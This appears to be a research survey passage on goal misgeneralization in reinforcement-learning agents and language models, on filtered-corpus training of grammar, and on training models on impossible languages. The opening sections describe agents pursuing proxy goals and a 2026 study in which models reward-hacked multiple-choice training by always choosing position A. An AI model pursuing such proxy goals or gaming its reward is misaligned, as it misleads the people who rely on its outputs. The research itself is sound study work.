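When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin much more often, and more such levels helped further. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was originally always in the upper right corner. The team then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So it may matter how wide a range of cases the examples that distinguish the two goals cover, as well as how many such examples there are.

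### Which goal did the agent learn?

Researchers can find that an agent has the wrong goal without knowing what its goal is. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level, because the coin had always been next to it in training. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. This suggests that it had learned to move in one direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, instead describes the agent as going to the coin's original location.

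The training method also produced a critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the same goal.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This was an error only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training data fit both goals.

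Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They added the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. As a provisional test of capability, they asked whether a little further training or a better prompt would produce the right behaviour.

One of their examples shows that training data need not be perfectly ambiguous for this to happen. An agent earned reward for apples, lost it when monsters attacked, and could pick up shields for protection. During training, each game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In longer test games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data contained evidence against that goal, since apples brought reward and shields never did, but an agent that always favoured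 shields would still have done well in the short games. Agents trained on games of 100 steps encountered periods without monsters and did not have the problem.

Shah and colleagues also found a case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, by prompting it without further training. The prompt contained 10 example dialogues about arithmetic. Each problem had two unknown quantities, so the computer in the dialogue always asked for their values before answering. When Gopher was given "6 + 2" to evaluate, it output "What's 6?" The examples fit both the rule "ask for what you need" and the rule "ask something before you answer".

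### Tests of ambiguous goals since 2025

Newer studies check more directly whether an agent fails because of its goal rather than a lack of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores each agent on levels where the intended and substitute goals agree, to confirm its skill. On levels where they disagree, it scores the agent by both goals, although the substitute goal played no part in training. A low score for the intended goal and a high score for the substitute are much better evidence of misgeneralization than a low score alone.

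*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the CoinRun design to language models. The training questions were multiple-choice, and option A was always correct, so the reward fit both "choose the right answer" and "choose A". The models learned to choose by position, and their behaviour also shifted on data they had never trained on. The fixed answer position closely matches the coin's fixed place at the end of the level, but it is a surface feature like those Warstadt and colleagues used. The experiment does not test a choice between two values that a person might hold.

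*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a grid where it needed a key to open a door and reach its goal. The agent succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the agent no longer needed the key, but the key still systematically influenced its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues had a similar result, in which agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys they didn't need. However, Langosco and colleagues controlled how many keys and chests their agents encountered in training. The 2026 test varied only the environment, so it cannot show whether ambiguous training data caused the attraction to keys.

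## Removing a grammatical construction and testing whether models still learn it, 2021–2026

Most of the experiments with two competing rules used artificial sentences, which leave out most of what might help a learner. Indirect evidence for a rule about questions could come from passives, relative clauses, verb agreement or many other patterns in ordinary text, and nobody can list them all in advance. Warstadt (2022), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, describes how Mulligan and colleagues tried to supply this indirect evidence piece by piece. The added evidence sometimes made the models less likely to move the first auxiliary, but never made them move the main one consistently. Warstadt therefore started with natural text, which should already contain most of the useful evidence, and removed only the direct evidence for the rule.

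### Early filters for "any" and for questions

An early study, *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denic and colleagues, 2021), examined words like "any" and "ever", which linguists call negative polarity items. "I don't have any pets" is acceptable, but "I have any pets" is not. The paper relates this difference to the inferences a sentence allows. "I don't have pets" implies "I don't have dogs". Contexts that allow this step from the general to the particular are called downward monotone, and "any" is usually acceptable in them. "I have pets" does not imply "I have dogs", and "any" is not acceptable there.

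Jumelet and colleagues trained recurrent networks on filtered text and then used small classifiers to examine their activations. The networks distinguished downward-monotone contexts from others, and this distinction correlated strongly with where they accepted words like "any". So the networks had probably learned something more general than a list of words such as "not", which would explain how they could handle a context that was missing from training.

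Warstadt's filter targeted questions with two auxiliaries. Linguists had long argued about how often children hear them. Legate and Yang estimated their frequency at 0.07%, compared with 1.2% for other grammatical choices that children master at about the same age. They concluded that 0.07% was too little for a learner without an innate bias. Warstadt objects that this ignores indirect evidence, and that as long as a corpus contains any direct evidence, counting it does not show whether learners need it.

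The filter removed sentences that appeared to have an auxiliary before its subject and more than one verb that could have moved there. To be safe, it treated every sentence with a question mark as having a moved auxiliary. Warstadt checked the filter on hand-parsed sentences, where it caught an estimated 216 of 218 genuine examples and wrongly flagged about 210 other sentences. This trade-off is reasonable because deleting extra sentences does little harm, while a missed example could reveal the rule to a model. Warstadt then pretrained 48 models from scratch. Direct evidence often helped them learn the structural rule but was not always necessary.

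### Fifteen filters on one corpus

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to 15 phenomena in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024). They began with 3.05 million sentences (83 million tokens) from English Wikipedia and used a parser to label each word's part of speech and grammatical relations. Most filters searched those labels. The filter for subjects like "a sketch of lights" removed 18.5% of sentences, more than any other. The narrowest filters removed about one sentence in 10,000.

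To keep the corpora comparable, the team randomly cut the full text and all 15 filtered versions to 2.4 million sentences each. Token counts still differed by up to 4.2%, because some filters mostly removed long sentences. The team trained transformers and LSTMs of about 67 million parameters, with five random seeds per corpus, or 160 models in total. The tests came from BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs.

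Twelve of the filters are structural and remove a whole configuration of words. The other three are lexical and remove a construction only when it contains words from the test. The passive filter, for example, deletes passive sentences with the verbs BLiMP uses, like "insulted". The model still trains on other verbs in the passive and on "insulted" in active sentences, and it has to combine the two. A lexical filter therefore tests whether a model extends a familiar construction to a new word, while a structural filter tests whether it can handle a configuration it has never trained on.

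In symbols, the accuracy delta for a type of model M, a filter F and a test set B is

accΔ(M, F, B) = acc(M_F, B) − acc(M_full, B),

where M_F is the model trained on filtered text and M_full is the one trained on the full text. Take the filter for sentences like "Only students have ever complained about morning classes", which removes every sentence with a negative polarity item after "only". Dai and colleagues later rescored the published full-text transformers on about half of the relevant test pairs and got 83.0%. The transformers' delta for this filter was −29.3 points, so the filtered models must have scored about 54%:

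53.7 − 83.0 = −29.3.

That is barely above chance, so the transformers had learned almost nothing about "ever" after "only" from the rest of the text.

This filter was an exception. On the tests that each filter targeted, the mean delta was −4.62 points for transformers and −5.41 for LSTMs, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Averaged over all 67 test sets, most of which had nothing to do with the filter, the deltas were close to zero. The means hide some large differences between the architectures, though:

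| Removed from the training text | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | −29.3 | −6.9 |
| Subjects with a prepositional phrase ("a sketch of lights") | −7.9 | −23.2 |
| The test's own nouns as subjects | −6.4 | −3.8 |

The transformers predicted ordinary text better, with a perplexity of 47 against 54 (lower is better), but neither architecture was better overall at generalizing to the missing constructions. At least at this scale, perplexity is a poor guide to how a model will extend a rule.

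The averages also need correcting for tests on which models do poorly even without filtering. In Dai and colleagues' rescoring, the published full-text transformers got 53% on one of the tests with "themselves", 47% on another ("It's herself who Karen criticized") and 33% on questions like "Should I ever join?". If models didn't learn a rule from the full text, a delta near zero after filtering wouldn't show whether indirect evidence is enough to learn it, but it would still pull the average toward zero.

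### What a model can learn from the remaining text

For most filters, including the one that targets "a sketch of lights", Patil and colleagues could point to plausible indirect evidence in the remaining text. A filter for phrases like "these red cars" leaves "these cars". A filter for reflexives after a relative clause, as in "actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", leaves sentences like "Mary's brother hurt himself". When a filter removes "ever" after "only", the model can still learn from "ever" in questions and after "not".

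In the last case the transformers mostly failed anyway, so models do not always use the related sentences available to them. English also does not allow "at least" or "at most" under a negation, which rules out sentences like "No man has revealed at least five forks". Patil and colleagues' models generalized in this case, although the researchers had no clear idea what in the filtered text could teach the rule.

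None of these results identifies which sentences helped.

### Unchanged accuracy can hide a weaker preference

Accuracy only measures which sentence of a pair is more probable. Patil and colleagues also measured the margin, the difference between the two log probabilities. For models trained on the full text, the margin averaged 2.99 for transformers and 2.41 for LSTMs. With natural logarithms, this means the grammatical sentence was typically about 20 times as probable as the ungrammatical one for a transformer and 11 times for an LSTM.

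Filtering generally moved these margins toward zero. If it lowers every margin on a test by 1, a pair with a margin of 3 drops to 2 and still counts as correct, while a pair at 0.5 drops to −0.5 and becomes an error. If the full model had margins well above 1 on nearly every pair, accuracy would hardly change, even though the filtered model would be much less certain. Patil and colleagues found that this was why some phenomena looked robust.

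The same thing could happen in a test of values that only records whether a model refused a request. Removing relevant examples from training could bring the model much closer to complying without changing the refusal rate.

Transformers were also less stable under filtering than LSTMs, despite similar average scores. Their margins on individual test pairs before and after filtering correlated less strongly.

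### Tracing "a beautiful five days" to more common phrases

Misra and Mahowald tested specific hypotheses about what helps models learn one rare construction, found in phrases like "a beautiful five days". It occurred 2,448 times in their 100-million-word corpus, in about 0.02% of utterances. They deleted these occurrences and trained new models.

Their test was stricter than an ordinary minimal pair. A model had to score the correct phrase above four corrupted versions: one in the wrong order ("a five beautiful days") and one each without the article, the adjective and the number. Guessing would succeed in (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of cases. They scored each phrase C with

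SLOR(C) = (1/|C|) × log [ p_model(C | preceding words) / p_unigram(C) ],

where |C| is the phrase's length and p_unigram is its probability based on word frequencies alone. Deleting sentences changes how common individual words are, and dividing by p_unigram keeps that from driving the result.

Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained with every detected example removed scored 47%. Models that predict each word from only the previous one or three words scored 0%, so counts of short word sequences cannot explain the other models' success.

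Misra and Mahowald also replaced the real phrases in the training text with scrambled ones like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on the altered text scored 37% on the scrambled order and about 43% on the correct order, which they had never seen in training. The models learned the correct order better from the rest of the English text than they learned the scrambled order from thousands of direct examples.

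To find out where the support came from, they removed other kinds of phrase as well:

- **Plurals treated as one quantity.** These are phrases such as "a few plums" and sentences such as "6 months is a long time", about 63,000 in all. Without them, the unseen construction became 36.5% less likely on average.
- **Adjectives after "a".** In the corpus, an adjective follows "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as a number does, which alone makes "a beautiful five" more natural than "a five beautiful". Evening out the two frequencies also had a large effect.
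- **The same phrase with another determiner**, as in "the usual forty dollars fine". Removing these 15,781 cases made almost no difference, though they look most like the target.

As a control, they removed random sentences that contained none of the suspected patterns, matching the amount of text removed in the largest of these deletions. Scores stayed higher than after the deletions that had lowered them, so losing text was not the main cause of the drop.

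The effect of adjectives after "a" shows that part of the models' success rested on a shallow cue. The effect of plural quantities is harder to explain that way, because removing them barely affected models limited to four-word sequences, while balancing the adjectives and numbers affected those models strongly. Even when trained without any examples of the construction, the full models also rated "a blue five pencils" as worse than phrases with adjectives of quantity, as people do.

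When the 2,448 direct examples stayed in the corpus, removing the related phrases mattered much less. Misra and Mahowald also split these examples into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide range of words in each slot and one with a few words repeated. Models trained on the varied half generally gave new phrases higher scores. The exception was variety in the numbers, which made no clear difference. In Qin and colleagues' earlier work with artificial sentences, models likewise extended a rule only when the copied sentences were varied enough.

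This approach depends on guessing correctly what might help models learn a construction, and a reasonable guess can be wrong. English allows "made the rabbit disappear" but not "disappeared the rabbit". According to the theory of statistical preemption, learners avoid the second form because they keep hearing the first where they might have expected the second. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) tested models just before and just after training batches that contained a verb in the "made … disappear" pattern. Under this theory, the batches should have discouraged the ungrammatical form, but they seemed to encourage it, perhaps because the models treated the two patterns as similar.

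### Searching for indirect evidence with influence functions

Dai and colleagues ranked every sentence in the training corpus using influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how it would change if one training sentence counted for less.

The idea rests on gradients. The gradient of a sentence's loss gives the direction in which changing the parameters would make the model predict that sentence worse, so training on the sentence pushes the parameters the opposite way. A grammar test has a gradient too. If the two gradients point in similar directions, then training on the sentence also improves the test result. The estimated effect of removing sentence i is

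f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here f is the loss on the grammar test, θ the trained parameters, θ₋ᵢ the parameters when the model is trained without sentence i, and N the number of training sentences. q is the gradient of the test loss, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on sentence i. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A single sentence can't move the parameters far in directions where the loss on the rest of the corpus curves sharply, and H⁻¹ accounts for this. A positive result means the test loss would rise without the sentence, so the sentence was helping.

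Accuracy has no useful gradient because it jumps from wrong to right, so Dai and colleagues used a smooth loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The gradient weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 for an undecided pair and about 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3, so the search concentrates on sentences that support weak preferences. They also rescaled the scores to keep sentences with unusually large gradients from filling the top of the list.

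They did this for Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, using five transformers trained on the full corpus. For each phenomenon, they kept the direct evidence in the training text but deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked other sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, before retraining. They used different minimal pairs for the ranking and the final test, although both sets came from the same templates.

In the matched control, removing random sentences moved the average score on a phenomenon by as much as 4.7 points, so a drop of that size on a single test could be noise and would mean little on its own.

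Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon and every model. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Phenomenon | Full text | Random sentences removed | Indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this mouse", not "this mice" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "a sketch of lights doesn't" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% |
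| "ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| "at least" and "at most" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

The 6.3% score in the last row means that the model almost always preferred the ungrammatical sentence. A model that had simply lost its knowledge of the rule would score about 50%, so something in the remaining text must have pushed it toward the ungrammatical sentence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for poorly learned phenomena, the deletion may have changed the models' preferences about BLiMP's sentence templates rather than their knowledge of the rule.

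Accuracy generally fell more on phenomena that the full models handled worse (rank correlation −0.78). The clearest exception is "ever" after "only". The full models scored above 80% on it, but accuracy still fell 42 points more than with random deletions. It was also the transformers' main failure when Patil and colleagues removed the direct evidence. Two quite different deletions therefore exposed the same weakness, which the full models' good score did not reveal.

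The indirect evidence was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3. Evidence for one phenomenon did help with closely related ones. Deleting the evidence for phrases like "this store" lowered accuracy on phrases like "this gray book" by about 8 points, and vice versa.

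### Shared structure and shared words

Dai and colleagues tested whether the influential sentences mattered merely because they shared words with the test. They removed the 60,000 sentences that overlapped most with the test's vocabulary, as measured by BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank texts by shared words. For nearly every phenomenon, the models did about as well as after random deletions. The influential sentences also had only slightly higher BM25 scores than random sentences, 1.15 to 1.33 times as high.

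Grammatical structure mattered more. Each filter for direct evidence has several conditions, and a sentence can meet some but not all of them. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has a reflexive that refers to the subject but lacks the relative clause that the filter also requires. In the 11 phenomena where this could be compared, the influential sentences met the structural conditions 1.3 to 62 times as often as random ones, with a median of 4.7.

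For the lexical filters, part of this similarity follows from how they define direct evidence. Dai and colleagues list "It is not positioned to compete with those products" as indirect evidence for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns. The sentence is an ordinary example of that agreement, and it counts as indirect only because "products" isn't one of BLiMP's nouns.

Direct evidence was also more common near the top of the full ranking than in the corpus as a whole. For example, it made up 90 of the 100 most influential sentences for "There aren't many lights darkening". But its median share of the top 60,000 sentences was only 5.7%, which helps explain why deleting all of it often reduced performance so little. When Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 direct examples for the five phenomena that had enough, accuracy fell less than when they removed indirect evidence. However,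 they chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence is more useful sentence for sentence.

Influence functions may be unreliable because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely so for neural networks, and because the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, can't be computed exactly at this scale. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all sentences with a certain property, retrained to confirm that the corresponding ability came from those sentences, and checked whether influence functions would have found them. The highly ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property, and the kind of relevance varied with the setting.

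Much of this doubt does not apply to Dai and colleagues' main result, because accuracy fell when they retrained without the selected sentences. This shows that the 60,000 sentences matter as a group, though the ranking is imperfect and any one of them could have been selected by mistake.

### Where indirect evidence was not enough

Some experiments have found little generalization from indirect evidence. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the training text. Some models trained on direct evidence of how a word behaves, such as "[word] loves herself", while others trained only on more complex sentences, such as "[word] helping the child loves herself". The models learned from the direct examples but not from the indirect ones. One possible reason these results differ from those of filtering experiments is that a filtered corpus still contains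 the test's words in many other sentences, while an invented word occurs only where the experimenters put it.

Yang and colleagues tested the classic poverty-of-the-stimulus cases on corpora of the size and kind that children encounter. Only two of their four phenomena had direct evidence to remove, namely questions with two auxiliaries and reflexives with several possible antecedents. These are the transformers' scores with and without it:

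| Words of training text | Questions, filtered | Questions, unfiltered | Reflexives, filtered | Reflexives, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| 30 million | 54.7% | 53.3% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| 50 million | 53.8% | 54.1% | 65.1% | 62.1% |

Filtering made almost no difference to accuracy. For questions, however, all the scores are close to 50%, and even with 100 million words of unfiltered text, the transformers got only 51.9%. The models learned very little about questions with or without filtering, so the small differences in accuracy don't show that they learned from indirect evidence.

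The results for reflexives are more encouraging, because accuracy rose with more training on filtered text, though mostly for one kind of sentence. Between 10 million and 50 million words, accuracy rose from 61% to 80% on sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", but only from 45% to 50% on sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". Children's accuracy on reflexives rises from about 58% at age four to 89% at six, though their tests differ too much from the models' for an exact comparison.

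Yang and colleagues also tried building helpful biases into models. They guided one model's attention with grammatical trees, pretrained another briefly on strings of nested brackets, and weighted recent words more heavily in a third early in training. These changes improved scores on broad grammar tests, but gains on the four classic phenomena were smaller and inconsistent. A bias that helps with grammar in general may therefore do little for the cases where evidence is scarcest.

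Other failures occur without any filtering. English questions usually cannot ask about something inside certain clauses, so "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is unacceptable. There are exceptions, such as "Which report did you file without reading?", where the question word belongs to both verbs. *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2022) used neural networks to examine what the linguistic evidence can support. According to Yang and colleagues, pretrained models captured many of the restrictions, but Lan and colleagues found that they were not sensitive to exceptions of this kind.

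Much larger models have overcome at least some of these difficulties. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose the grammatical sentence in each pair, and it scored above 90% on all nine of their subtests. Its training text was not filtered, so the result does not show how much the model's performance depends on direct evidence.

### Missed examples, side effects and small models

Few teams have closely examined how much their filters miss. Yang and colleagues read 1,000 of the most suspicious sentences left in their filtered corpus for each of the two phenomena. They found no missed questions and six missed reflexives, including "People like her don't often get themselves murdered," and estimated that about 30 useful examples remained among 1.5 million sentences. Misra and Mahowald's search found 17 of 18 examples in their last hand-checked sample, and the one it missed appeared to contain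 a typing error. Patil and colleagues relied on deliberately broad filters. Dai and colleagues reused those filters and did not check by hand how many direct examples had ended up among their indirect evidence.

A broad filter also removes sentences it doesn't need to, which changes the mix of the remaining text. In Yang and colleagues' study, transformers did better on "wanna" when trained on filtered text than on unfiltered text, scoring 78% against 65% at 10 million words. They suggest that removing other questions made those with "wanna" relatively more common. But the filters removed only about 0.3% of sentences, and scores varied by more than ten points between random seeds in some conditions, so chance may be a better explanation. LSTMs did worse on "wanna" when trained on filtered text.

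Most of these studies have been small because training the models takes so much computing time. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models, which took about 5,700 hours on fast graphics processors. They cite evidence that changes in training data affect small and large models in correlated ways, which gives some reason to expect similar results at larger scales. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who found that the texts that most influence larger models share fewer words with the test. The indirect evidence that a large model learns from may therefore be more abstract and harder for a filter to detect.

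## Training on impossible languages, 2024–2026

Experiments with impossible languages focus on a model's inductive bias, while the results of filtered-corpus training also depend on the evidence left in the text. Researchers rewrite every sentence of a corpus by some unnatural rule, train one model on the result and another on the original, and compare how well each learns its own text. If both learn equally well, the experiment provides no evidence of a bias toward the natural language.

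### The claim that language models can learn anything

Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it in the ordinary way. The standard example is a language with rules that count words. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) contrasts such rules with the way English forms questions, where sentence structure determines which word moves to the front. The word "will" moves in both "The dog will bark" and "The dog in the corner will bark", though it is the third word in the first sentence and the sixth in the second. According to Hunter, such structural patterns are everywhere in natural languages, and linguists know of no pattern in these languages that only a counting rule can describe.

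In 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in The New York Times that systems like ChatGPT "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They argued that people are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn, while a language model learns any language equally well. If so, a model's success with English would not be evidence of how people learn, because the model would learn a language no child could learn just as well.

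*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) found that the critics who made this claim cited only one experiment, a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. In that study, recurrent networks trained on reversed and otherwise unnatural text still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. Kallini and colleagues set out to compare natural and impossible languages directly.

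### Shuffled, reversed and counted English

They started from BabyLM, an English corpus meant to resemble the language a child encounters, and wrote a program for each impossible language that changed every sentence. GPT-2 splits "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." into nine tokens, because it breaks "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf" and counts the full stop. The programs turn this sentence into the following:

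| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for each sentence length | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within every three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every second token first, then the skipped ones | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
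| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a randomly placed marker, R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | Reverse the whole sentence, including the marker | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Token counting | Put the verb's ending, S, four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word counting | Put the verb's ending four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

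"They clean his very messy bookshelf." also has nine tokens, so the fixed shuffle puts them in the same order: "clean They messy books he lf very . his". A model could in principle learn that order, whereas the random shuffle has no order to learn.

The shuffles were compared with ordinary English, the reversals with English that had the marker R in the same random place, and the counting rules with English that had the ending directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf." Because the last two controls also contained the extra markers, the markers alone could not cause a difference.

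Kallini and colleagues trained five GPT-2 small models from scratch on each language, with different random seeds. At intervals during training, they measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences in the model's own language. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A model that learns a language faster reaches a low perplexity in fewer steps.

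After about 500 steps, the curves had clearly separated. Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, for which it was lower when fewer tokens were reordered at a time. Ordinary English stayed lowest throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed from theirs only slightly. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported GPT-2 perplexities 84% above the control for a random shuffle but only 1% above it for full reversal.

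Because the counting languages were so close, Kallini and colleagues examined them more closely. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives a token, so that a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. In the control language, "He clean" should lead to S, and a sentence that continues directly with "his" is ungrammatical. The difference

surprisal("his") − surprisal(S), both after "He clean",

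is large if the model has learned where the ending belongs. Models trained on the control language had the largest differences, followed by those trained on token counting and then word counting. All of them learned where to expect the ending, but the counting rules took longer and the models learned them less well.

In a final test, the team gave a model the beginning of a sentence with a singular subject and replaced some of the model's activations with those from the same sentence with a plural subject. If the model then preferred the plural ending, the replaced activations must have carried the subject's number. In all three languages, this information stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer and then moved to the last token before the ending. The models used the same internal method for the unnatural rules as for the natural one, though they developed it sooner for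 the natural rule.

### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models' bias is related to information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. In "his very messy bookshelf", each word helps predict the next. The fixed shuffle in the table puts "very" just before the full stop and "his" after it. They attribute the models' preference for locality to training on next-word prediction. People also process sentences a word at a time, with limited memory, which may be why natural languages tend to keep related words together.

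This idea explains the order of the results fairly well. Reversing a sentence keeps all neighbouring words together, a local shuffle moves words only a short distance, and a fixed shuffle scatters them. But the languages differ in other ways too, so Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) varied locality while holding overall unpredictability constant in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*.

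They used only reversible rules that keep a sentence's length. Under such a rule, each original sentence corresponds to exactly one rewritten sentence, which is just as probable. The language's total entropy, or uncertainty, is therefore the same before and after, and a perfect model would have the same loss on both. What changes is how well the last few words predict the next one. Someya and colleagues measure this by m-local entropy,

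Hₘ = Σ_c P(c) × H(next token | c),

where c is a sequence of m − 1 preceding tokens. The measure is high when even someone who knows the language's statistics perfectly could predict little from those few tokens.

The team rewrote about 200,000 sentences from a newspaper corpus in 123 ways and trained transformers and LSTMs on each version and on the original. Local entropy, measured with three preceding tokens as context, was 2.92 for the original, 2.98 for reversed text, 3.76 for the even-odd shuffle and 4.60 for the fixed shuffle. Across all 124 corpora, local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in the models' test loss. The team also found a similar relationship in artificial languages generated by random automata.

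Someya and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and doesn't show how local uncertainty slows learning. The evidence also points to a different bias from the one in the original dispute. Linguists also count reversed English as impossible, but reversal barely affects locality, and the models learned reversed English nearly as well as normal English. The models seem to learn text with strong local patterns more easily, whether or not a human could learn the language.

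### Are the hard languages just more complex?

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) draw a different conclusion from the same experiments. They point out that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. Of the two hardest, one was random, so there was nothing to learn. The other used a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, which in effect made it many languages, and any theory of learning would predict that many arbitrary rules are harder to learn than one.

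They also argue that a model's failures and successes at learning languages carry different weight as evidence. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so every learner will find some languages hard. But if a model easily learns a language that people can't, that counts directly against it as a theory of human learning.

Whether the complexity objection works depends on what "complex" means. One meaning is that the text is inherently harder to predict. If p is the true distribution of the language and q is the model's, the model's average loss splits into two parts:

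loss = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the language's own entropy, and no learner's average loss can fall below it. D(p‖q) measures how far the model falls short of a perfect one, and only this part depends on the learner. The nine tokens of the bookshelf sentence can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 orders, so even a model that knew which nine tokens were coming would need more than 18 bits to predict a random order of them. The high perplexity of the random shuffle is thus partly a property of the text. Bowers and Mitchell are right about this language, and Someya and colleagues cite it as a case where raw loss can mislead.

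The fixed shuffle has the same entropy as English, so it isn't more complex in that sense. But its rules take much longer to describe, because they have to list a separate order for every sentence length, so the objection still has force here.

The even-odd shuffle is harder for Bowers and Mitchell to explain. A single short rule covers sentences of every length, and it is about as simple as "reverse the sentence". Yet in Jia and colleagues' experiment, the shuffle raised GPT-2's perplexity by 30%, versus 1% for full reversal. Locality predicts that difference, but rule length does not.

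A mismatch in complexity can also make an unnatural language look easy. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) rearranged noun phrases in English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. In one version, "the three fantastically interesting books" became "books three the fantastically interesting", an order that linguists have not found to be the norm in any language. Perplexity fell slightly, although only the fall in English was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suspect the rearranged text was more predictable because the rearrangement put every noun phrase into one order, removing exceptions such as "a beautiful five days".

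The researchers then tested whether each model gave the order in its own training text a higher probability than the alternative. Models trained on natural text did better on this test than models trained on either of the two unattested orders, showing a preference for the natural languages that did not appear in the perplexity ranking.

Slower learning is evidence of an inductive bias only when the two corpora are equally complex, and the same would hold for a comparison between familiar and arbitrary systems of norms. Researchers can match entropy by rewriting a corpus reversibly, or subtract each language's entropy from the loss, as Someya and colleagues did for their artificial languages. Researchers should also choose rules of similar length.

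### Counting compared with structure

Hunter makes a different objection, which applies even if the texts are equally predictable. The verb's ending is four words away from the verb in the word-counting language but right next to it in the control, so the languages differ in this separation as well as in whether they have a counting rule. Linguists claim that structure, rather than counting, determines where related elements go when they are apart, but they never claimed that separation is unnatural.

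A fair comparison would separate the ending from the verb in both languages. Hunter suggests keeping the counting rule and comparing it with one that puts the ending after the verb's object:

| Counting rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |

In both columns the ending can be several words from the verb, but only the right-hand rule depends on which words form a phrase. Such a corpus is hard to produce automatically, because a parser has to find the end of every object and linguists disagree about some cases. Hunter also considers counting from the auxiliary and leaving the ending next to the verb in the structural language. But that makes the structural language more predictable, because its ending always follows a verb, while the ending in the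 other language follows all sorts of words.

Hunter argues that Kallini and colleagues' comparison cannot detect a bias against counting in models, but does not argue that models lack one. The linguists' best-known example of an impossible rule therefore remains largely untested.

### Other natural languages

Kallini and colleagues used only English. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages, which kept the content equal. Eleven of the languages had lower average perplexity than all their shuffled and reversed versions at every stage of training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. In French, Italian and Portuguese, some of the gaps shrank as training continued.

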